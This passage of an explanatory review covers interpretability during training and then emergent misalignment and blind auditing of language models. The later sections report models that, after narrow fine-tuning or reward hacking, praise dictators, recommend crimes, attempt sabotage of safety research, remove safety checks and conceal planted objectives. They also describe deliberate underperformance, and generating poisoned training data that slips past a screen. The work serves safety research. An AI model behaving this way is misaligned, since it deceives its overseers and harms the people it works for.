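In ResNet18, accuracy got steadily worse once selectivity fell below about 0.10. Raising selectivity was far more harmful. Even the weakest encouragement tested significantly lowered accuracy in all three networks, and at α = 5 the accuracy of ResNet18 fell to about 25 per cent. Strong encouragement also left many neurons in ResNet20 permanently inactive. Using a different type of neuron prevented this, but accuracy still fell, so the inactive neurons were not the main cause of the drop.

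A network might also have evaded the penalty by spreading its response to cats over several neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. Penalizing selectivity in single neurons made these combinations less selective too, though it hardly changed them in the last two layers before the output. The combinations also remained more selective than single neurons. The networks had therefore not stopped representing classes. The penalty also exempted the output layer, which has to be selective because it produces the classification. The experiment shows that good accuracy does not depend on high selectivity in the individual neurons before the output.

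Saphra told Quanta Magazine that performance improves when training prevents these neurons from developing. On ordinary images, this is true of the network trained on Tiny ImageNet, but the two trained on CIFAR10 performed the same or slightly worse. Leavitt and Morcos later found that less selective networks were more robust to natural disturbances but more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool the network.

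### The first epoch

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. They trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 90 epochs on the full ImageNet collection and examined its checkpoints. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but not to zero.

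The researchers discouraged selectivity in these layers with a penalty of α = −20, much stronger than most of those in the 2020 experiment. The network was much less accurate throughout training when they applied this penalty from the start, but it did almost as well as an ordinary network when they began after one epoch or later. A mild penalty of α = −1 did little harm even from the start, which fits the earlier results.

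Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons left in the early and middle layers are vestigial. They suggest that the network at first behaves almost like a single layer, so all its layers learn crude class detectors together, and later layers use those of earlier ones. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high and the selective neurons remained important.

The evidence that selective neurons matter early in training is weaker than the evidence that they are dispensable later. Removing selective neurons did more harm in the first epochs than afterwards, but in the early and middle layers, removing random neurons did even more harm at every stage. A strong penalty might also disrupt the first epoch for reasons unrelated to selectivity. Strongly encouraging selectivity for the first four epochs also made the network much worse, so this stage may be sensitive to any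 large disturbance. When the researchers switched off the penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs.

### Attention that follows grammar

The second set of experiments concerns BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Like other transformers, it passes information between words through components called attention heads, some of which specialise in one grammatical relation. In "The cat chased a small mouse", one head might link "mouse" to "small" and another might link it to "chased".

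In 2019 one group of researchers described these specialised heads, and another found that removing them did more harm than removing other heads. This suggests that BERT relies on them for grammar, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) offer another possible explanation in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. The heads could be vestigial but still entangled with the rest of the network. Suppose a head's output has become useless and a later layer has learned to cancel it out. If a researcher removes the head, the cancelling signal remains and disrupts the network. Ablation can therefore make a structure look more important than it is, as well as less important.

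Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models trained from different random starts and found no correlation between how closely a model's attention followed grammar and how well the model handled grammar. This gave no support to the idea that the heads matter. But all 25 models had developed the attention pattern, so the comparison cannot show what would happen without it. A model may need only a certain amount of the pattern, in which case differences above that level would not affect how well it handles grammar.

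Chen and colleagues then trained BERT three times and examined checkpoints. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 tests of 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, the model should assign a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence with "himself". The attention pattern appeared abruptly at about 20,000 steps, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. The jumps remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with continuous measures, which can make apparent jumps disappear.

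The order of events fits the idea that the attention pattern makes the model's grammatical ability possible. But at the same time, the model was also getting better at predicting words from both short and long stretches of text, and estimates of its internal complexity began to rise. Any of these changes, or something nobody measured, might have led to both the attention pattern and the grammatical ability.

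### Suppressing the pattern

To find out, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. The table gives averages over three runs. Lower loss is better, and guessing would score 50 per cent on grammar.

| Attention pattern | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar at 100,000 steps | Grammar at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
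| Left alone | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |

Models with the pattern suppressed throughout training never showed the jump in grammar. Encouraging the pattern made both it and the jump appear earlier. Because the researchers manipulated the pattern directly, these results are much better evidence of a causal link than the order of events in an ordinary run.

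Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar is a little too strong. The suppressed models still did better than guessing, and with only three runs and standard errors of up to 5 percentage points, the size of the gap is uncertain. After fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, the suppressed models scored 73 per cent at 300,000 steps, compared with 74 for ordinary ones. The researchers acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it loses. The pattern is also not enough to make a model good, since the models that had the most of it were the worst at predicting hidden words.

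The penalty may have affected more than grammar, because grammatically related words are often close together and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the real cause could be a structure closely associated with the attention pattern. Penalising attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated would help separate the two explanations.

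Surprisingly, models with the attention pattern suppressed began to improve sooner, at about 6,000 steps, apparently by using words further away in the text. The researchers took this as a sign that the pattern competes with another useful strategy, so they tried suppressing the pattern only briefly. When they stopped after 3,000 steps, it appeared sooner and more strongly than in an ordinary run. Stopping during the transition at about 6,000 steps produced the worst models, and after longer suppression the pattern no longer appeared in a clear jump.

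Brief suppression improved the model, as the paper's summary says, but the gain was small and temporary. At 100,000 steps the loss was 1.75 with brief suppression and 1.77 without it. This comparison is slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose to suppress for 3,000 steps after finding that this gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps there was no difference.

### Following features through training

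Both experiments began with a structure researchers already suspected. More recent work tracks thousands of features through training to see which appear and when. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares studying a finished model to an autopsy, and hopes that tracking features during training will let developers notice unsafe mechanisms while they are forming.

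A feature is hard to follow through training because it may look different at each checkpoint. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder, on the activations from 32 checkpoints at once. A crosscoder produces one list of features for all the checkpoints and gives each feature a strength at every checkpoint, which is close to zero where the feature is absent. They applied this method to two models from Pythia, a family of language models, each with 154 published checkpoints.

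Some features existed before training began, because of the random starting values, and gradually faded. A feature in a trained model was therefore not necessarily learned. Most of the others began to form at around step 1,000. Before that, the model was mainly learning how common each word is and which words follow each other. Features that respond to the previous word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction heads rely on other heads that attend to the previous word. More complex features also tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

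Ge and colleagues also tested which features the smaller model used to match verbs to their subjects, as in "The teachers near the desk are". Different features were most important at different points in training, including one that marks phrases such as "near the desk" and two that mark where such phrases end. Removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt this task and two others, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore performance. But these ablations were done on saved models, so they show what each checkpoint relied on, not whether training could have succeeded in another way.

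Features can keep changing after performance has stopped improving. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints of a Pythia model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Features that responded to particular words gave way to ones that responded to whole grammatical categories, even after accuracy had levelled off. Genetic signals in the High Runner mice also kept changing after their running distance had levelled off.

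Other features seem to settle early. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) identifies about 50 long-lasting features in two small Pythia models and describes them as a scaffold for the rest. It reports that features appear, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than later, and that the scaffold is mostly in place by the end of that period. However, only two of its seven checkpoints, at steps 0 and 1,000, fall within that period (the first 1,430 of 143,000 steps), so they cannot show when between those steps the scaffold formed.

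*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) found that the layer where a feature is easiest to detect can shift as an image-processing network trains, mostly early on. A researcher who ablates the same layer at two checkpoints may therefore wrongly conclude that a feature has disappeared.

With so many features and measurements, some will change at the same time by chance. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) measures six kinds of change between checkpoints and looks for periods when several are large together. To estimate how much overlap to expect by chance, it shifts each measurement in time by a different amount, which keeps its ups and downs but breaks any link with the others. It then compares the real overlap with the shifted ones. Overlap above the chance level could still come from a common cause.

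### Missing checkpoints and single runs

Outside researchers usually can't do any of this with the most capable models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give researchers some access to a model's internals, and that researchers get to see more than one run of a large model even less often. Barez and colleagues credit public collections such as Pythia with making systematic studies of training possible.

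Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models from a public release, but only five included intermediate checkpoints, and these were too far apart to show exactly when the attention pattern appeared. The researchers had to train their own models to see it. Crosscoders also limit how many checkpoints can be studied, because the memory and computing they need grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

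Interventions are harder still, because each one requires training the network again. Leavitt and Morcos could train 20 replicates per setting because their networks were small. Chen and colleagues trained three, and analysed only the first 300,000 of a planned million steps because longer runs often became unstable. For a model that takes months and a large computing cluster to train, even one extra run may be too expensive. Fine-tuning usually costs far less, so researchers who study it can often save their own checkpoints and train their own replicates.

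## Language models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training

A language model that learns one narrow fault in fine-tuning can start giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. A biologist would call this a correlated response, because the training rewarded only the flawed code. Soligo and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts in a survey failed to predict this effect.

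*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's model misbehaved in 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions and in 6 per cent of its answers to 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how broad the change was, since hand-picked questions may happen to draw out the effect.

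In the most important control, the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The change therefore required examples in which an assistant gave flawed code to someone who had no use for it, not just examples that contained flawed code.

Nadaf, an independent researcher, could not reproduce this contrast in the answers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Versions trained on the insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for versions trained on the educational framing. But a more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gives to prewritten good and bad answers, showed a small difference in the expected direction at the first training step. The contrast may be weaker in smaller models, or there may have been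 too few misaligned answers to detect it.

Narrow training on subjects other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated questions in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and the correct sets did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

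A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training also became broadly misaligned, so the narrow training was doing more than wearing away safety training. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in reinforcement learning when they rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so they suspected that the training had drawn on something already present in the model.

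### Learning to cheat on training tasks

Developers usually reward wrong answers only by accident, as can happen when a model finds and exploits a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage.

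Wang and colleagues found a milder effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, and studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat about 80 per cent of the time. Both models scored zero on the 44 questions, but they more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they did not have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked a goal.

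Anyone who had used only the 44 questions would have concluded that learning to cheat had no side effects. Maze errors were a similarly narrow measure of rats' abilities. The two companies used different models and tests, so the results do not show why Anthropic's model went further.

### Finding the persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the mechanism by model diffing. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features. The rest of the procedure had four steps:

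1. Run the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 as candidates and steer the original model with each.
3. Keep the ten that made it most misaligned while no more than 10 per cent of its answers became incoherent.
4. Read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represents.

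The feature with the strongest effect, number 10 in the ranking, activates on speech by morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

They proposed that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, because the text it predicts contains them. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the characters who would give such advice, since this lowers the loss. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too. The reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers sometimes mentioned another character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

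The installation test is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their success in it. Steering the other way gives better evidence, because it reduced misalignment in models trained on several different sets of bad data. The rise in feature 10 also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, the feature rose when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad examples was 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

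Steering a model away from a behaviour can suppress it even if the steering direction had little to do with causing it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time after training on risky financial advice. The researchers did not look for the cause of the misalignment to find a steering direction, but used a direction for honesty taken from the model before this training. The rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2 per cent with one steering method and 20.8 per cent with another.

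The persona features also leave part of the behaviour unexplained. Steering with feature 10 made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas many of the misaligned models got facts wrong. Models trained on different data showed different mixes of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any model's mix. Wang and colleagues suggest that explaining how the features interact may require studying circuits.

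Model diffing, like comparing the gene activity of selected and unselected flies, turns up many incidental differences. A model trained on bad medical advice has also been trained on a lot of text about medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) deals with this by fine-tuning a second model on good advice from the same field and comparing the two. The second model serves as a control line, so changes due to the field cancel out. People still have to read descriptions of the 200 features that rose most and choose among them, so the method may favour features that sound sinister.

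### A direction shared by some models

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their colleagues looked for a simpler mechanism in small open models. Wang and colleagues report that Turner's group produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of its answers were coherent.

The researchers found a candidate direction by comparing a misaligned model's average activations over its misaligned and aligned answers, which is also how others find a direction for refusal. Unlike model diffing, this method involves only one model. Adding the direction to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing it from various misaligned models, including ones trained on other data, made them more aligned.

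The directions from separately trained models were also similar. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, it was mostly above 0.8. Nadaf used a different method on the published versions of three such models and found a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly altered models.

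However, all three datasets consisted of advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added models trained on insecure code. In Olmo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. The direction for insecure code was almost unrelated to either, with a similarity of 0.18 to the financial direction and −0.04 to the medical one.

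Li and colleagues then tried removing directions from the Olmo model that had learned bad medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| The one from the insecure-code model | 15.28% |

Removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment by a little over two-thirds, while removing the other model's direction more than tripled it. Removing a random direction as a further control would make the comparison easier to interpret, because removing any direction of similar importance might have disturbed the model. Even so, a developer could not safely assume that removing a direction found in one misaligned model would repair another.

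This does not directly contradict the results from GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues found feature 10 in the insecure-code models too, although those models had the most unusual combination of active features. Code and advice may share a mechanism in GPT-4o but not in Olmo, or a sparse autoencoder may find a common component that a simple difference of averages misses.

### Removing the structure before it can be used

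Nadaf asked whether the structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the original 14-billion-parameter model process the same responses twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Only the instruction changed, so the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described.

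He did this in four fields and extracted four directions from each, out of a possible 5,120. The sets of directions overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would. He saved the result before testing any misaligned model, so that he could not adjust it to fit the outcome. He then used it in removal and installation tests.

| Test | Result | Result with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% |
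| Remove them after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment disappeared | No reduction |
| Add them to the original model | Misaligned answers rose from 0% to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment |

These tests are unusually complete. The installation test used the ancestor itself, which the citrate researchers had failed to do in 2012, and the random directions give a base rate.

But the removal also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero. A model that cannot learn the narrow fault has nothing to generalise from, so the experiment cannot show whether Nadaf had removed the link between narrow and broad misbehaviour or the ability to play a bad adviser at all. The random directions also probably carried less of the model's normal activity than the ones he had chosen, and he did not run a control that matched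 for this.

Removing the same directions after the misalignment had formed eliminated only about a third of it (second row of the table). These directions may matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for producing it, as seems to be true of class-selective neurons in image classifiers. Or removal at that stage may just be a weaker intervention.

Three attempts to edit the structure out of a finished model's parameters also failed. In one of them, Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model and found about 97 per cent of them back in the space he had cleared. He also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a 7-billion-parameter model, in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They suggest that the training compensated for the steering. They ran each condition only once, but the result suggests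 that a direction which suppresses a behaviour in a finished model may not prevent it during training.

### Why the broad change wins

None of this explains why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would do. Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. They trained one to do this by adding a term to the loss that penalised departures from the original model's output probabilities. Without the penalty, training produced the broad solution, which had a lower loss and withstood small disturbances better.

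Oddly, a model that is harmful in general does better on medical questions than one that is harmful only on those questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question and is then heavily penalised for behaving normally.

For one word, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word in the training example. Suppose that a broadly harmful model always gives the right word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. A narrowly harmful model does equally well when it recognises the subject, but it misses one case in 50 and then gives the word a probability of only 0.001, for a loss of 6.91. Its average loss is

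0.98 × 0.69 + 0.02 × 6.91 ≈ 0.82

Gradient descent would favour the broad model even though nobody wanted it. The conjecture fits the measurements of Soligo and colleagues, but it explains only why an unconditional change has an advantage, not why that change leads the model to praise dictators.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by trying 29 schedules for changing the size of the training steps over time, using one model and one dataset. No schedule improved behaviour on other subjects without raising the training loss. This suggests that the broad solution is hard to avoid by adjusting the schedule, at least for that model and dataset.

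Nadaf contrasts two accounts of why narrow training produces broad misalignment. In the first, the bad examples act as evidence about what kind of author wrote them, and the model adjusts a representation of the author that it uses on every subject. In the second, the parameters that help with the narrow task also happen to influence other behaviour, so the breadth is a by-product of training.

The control with educational code favours the first account, since the code was the same and only its apparent purpose differed. However, the contrast did not appear in the answers of Nadaf's smaller model. Nadaf also tested whether the same total amount of bad data has more effect when it covers four fields. If the examples are evidence about an author, consistent faults in several fields should be stronger evidence than faults in one.

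Training on the mixture produced misaligned answers 26.9 per cent of the time, compared with 1.0 per cent for an equally varied mixture of good data, so variety alone was not responsible. But the average for single fields was 15.4 per cent, and the difference from the mixture could have been due to chance. A measure based on probabilities showed a small extra effect for misaligned answers, which reversed when Nadaf also took account of aligned answers. The experiment does not settle which of the two accounts is correct.

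Li and colleagues argue that researchers have overemphasised personas, and that a fault spreads to questions that the original model represents similarly to the training data. They tested this with 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, chosen because a model could plausibly give harmful answers to them. They measured the distance between the original model's activations for each question and its average activations for the training data, then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers.

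Answers tended to be more harmful when the question was closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, so the relationship is probably weaker for single questions. But the pattern held across many layers, and Zhang and colleagues also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterward.

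The account also explains why the form of the data matters. Li and colleagues converted training examples between ordinary conversation and code without changing their content, and the code versions produced about half as much misalignment. Most test questions are ordinary conversation, so they resemble advice more than code.

For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to play an evil character. The harmfulness of these answers had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08), although the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 between models. They conclude that a fine-tuned model has not simply switched to a general evil persona.

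This is good evidence against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but fine-tuning might still strengthen a harmful persona most on questions that resemble the training data. Distance from the training data predicts where bad answers will appear, but does little to explain why they sound villainous rather than merely wrong. It also failed to predict the effect of adding meaningless text to the end of a question, which could change the harmfulness of the answers considerably.

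Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest a third explanation, that narrow training might damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart as well as making one of them stronger. They propose testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep its original answers to questionnaires when it plays various characters. If the misalignment still appeared, it would not depend on that damage.

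### Effects that depend on the rest of the data

Wang and colleagues took a model that had developed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of correct code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Using 120 examples of good health advice instead reduced them to 0.5 per cent, but the resulting model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. The health advice had therefore suppressed the broad misalignment more thoroughly than the insecure coding that led to it.

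*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study by some of the same researchers that tested standard remedies for misalignment, including further training on harmless data. The remedies removed misalignment on ordinary questions, but it returned when the questions contained cues from the original training. A model that shows little misalignment on ordinary questions may therefore still be misaligned in contexts the test did not include.

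Developers also try to prevent the problem by screening training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, stress-tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to produce data that would pass a screen similar to those the company uses and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts.

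The contest was deliberately one-sided, the screen is only one of several defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models. But the result shows that what passes the screen can still be unsafe to train on.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean training data can strengthen misalignment that appears only in a particular context. They trained a small model on flawed examples that all shared one recognisable context. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers in that context only from 4.3 to 6.7 per cent. When the researchers mixed in clean examples without the shared context, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. In an ordinary context, the rate stayed about the same as before training.

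These figures average the highest rates from three runs, so they may exaggerate the effect. But every run had the same number of training steps, so longer training does not explain the effect. Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern with several harmless traits and in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

They explain it by comparison with animal learning. If a rat always sees a light and hears a tone just before it gets food, it cannot tell which one predicts the food. It may learn mostly about the light if the light is more noticeable. If the light then appears alone several times without food, the tone becomes the better predictor. In the flawed data, the kind of task and the context always occur together. Clean examples of the same task without the context show that the task does not predict the fault, so the model comes to associate the fault with the context.

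Clarke and colleagues turned this explanation into a simple statistical model, which reproduced the general shape of their results. They treat the explanation as a hypothesis because they did not look for the mechanism inside the networks. If it is right, the effect of a training example depends on the other examples present, which is similar to epistasis. Training a model on only the suspicious part of a dataset could then make that part look safer than it is.

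Examining the trained model might catch some of what a check of the data misses. When Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search using the training data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three of the sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had risen most. But they needed the questions to test whether the features caused the misbehaviour. They already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, so their task was easier than that of auditors who do not know what is wrong with a model.

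## Language models with a planted objective, examined by blind auditors

When a fault arises by accident, researchers have no known answer to check their findings against. For example, steering showed that persona features can make GPT-4o misbehave, but there was no independent record of how much of the misalignment they caused. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular fault, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it, so their findings can be checked. Findings from the simulated fly experiments could also be checked, because the researchers had chosen the favoured variants themselves.

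Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic proposed these games in 2025 to test audits. Researchers call the deliberately faulty models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

### A model that exploits its scorer

The first game was about reward models, which are networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers often use these predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. If the reward model has a bias, the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

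*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Marks's team planted an objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The team first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. It then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

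The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, so an auditor who noticed chocolate in an odd recipe had found only a symptom. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. Features from a sparse autoencoder were one of several ways to find it. Marks's team also introduced a way of questioning the model in which it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model had learned to hide its objective as the assistant, so it might reveal more when writing as the user.

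Four teams and one model are too few to show which method works best. The same people cannot repeat the blind audit once they know the planted objective, so researchers turned to automated auditors.

### Internal features or training data

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent, a language model with tools to question the target model, search its training data and inspect its features. The agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time, and it tended to settle on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so these rates may be too high.

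Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the tools may have worked partly as another way of searching the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on data that left those documents out.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to test whether an auditor could succeed without the training data. The autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, and the trained autoencoders recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Training does not directly reward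 true descriptions, and many contain invented details. For instance, the description produced for a text about Korean historical records included a source that does not appear in the text.

Agents with this tool found the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and read descriptions of this as an example of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder trained on similar general text revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

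However, the researchers read a layer where others had already found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who did not know what to look for might have chosen the wrong layer.

Searching the training data also worked well when agents searched the right stage. Agents that could search only data from the first stage of training often typed "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages.

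### Fourteen behaviours, each planted four ways

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with 40,000 documents that described it, and in others with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used examples of unrevealing answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and method of training against confession.

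An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools also relied on prompting the target, but used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when these prompts made the target continue raw text, 53.2 per cent when they made it write a user's message, and 51.6 per cent when they made it finish a reply whose opening words the helper had chosen. The same techniques without the helper did not raise the success rate, partly because the agent seldom used them well.

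Tools for reading or steering the model's activations helped mainly with the easiest group of models:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Milder | Almost no change |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

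Some individual gains were large. One model's scepticism of AI regulation appeared only when it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with the helper's prompts.

A tool could also mislead the agent. When the agent steered models towards honesty, they often produced false confessions of misalignment. The agent investigated these, and its overall success rate dropped to 22.3 per cent.

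Auditors may fail some tests of this kind because the behaviour was not planted successfully. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. The success rates above come from the larger Llama models, in which Sheshadri and colleagues had confirmed that every behaviour was stronger than in the original model.

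Plain questioning can fail because the model may not give useful answers. *Pando* (2026) tests this by teaching models a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some of the models explain their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. Questioning matched or beat every internal method when the explanations were truthful. When they were false or missing, methods that measure how strongly the answer depends on each part of the input had an advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which conversation was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

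### Clean models and false alarms

AuditBench cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model, because every model in it has a planted fault. The agent can also make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind auditing game at Anthropic with five models. Three were versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the team had trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 per cent for the saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

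Two benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarm in two models is (1 − f)², which falls to 5 per cent only when

f = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

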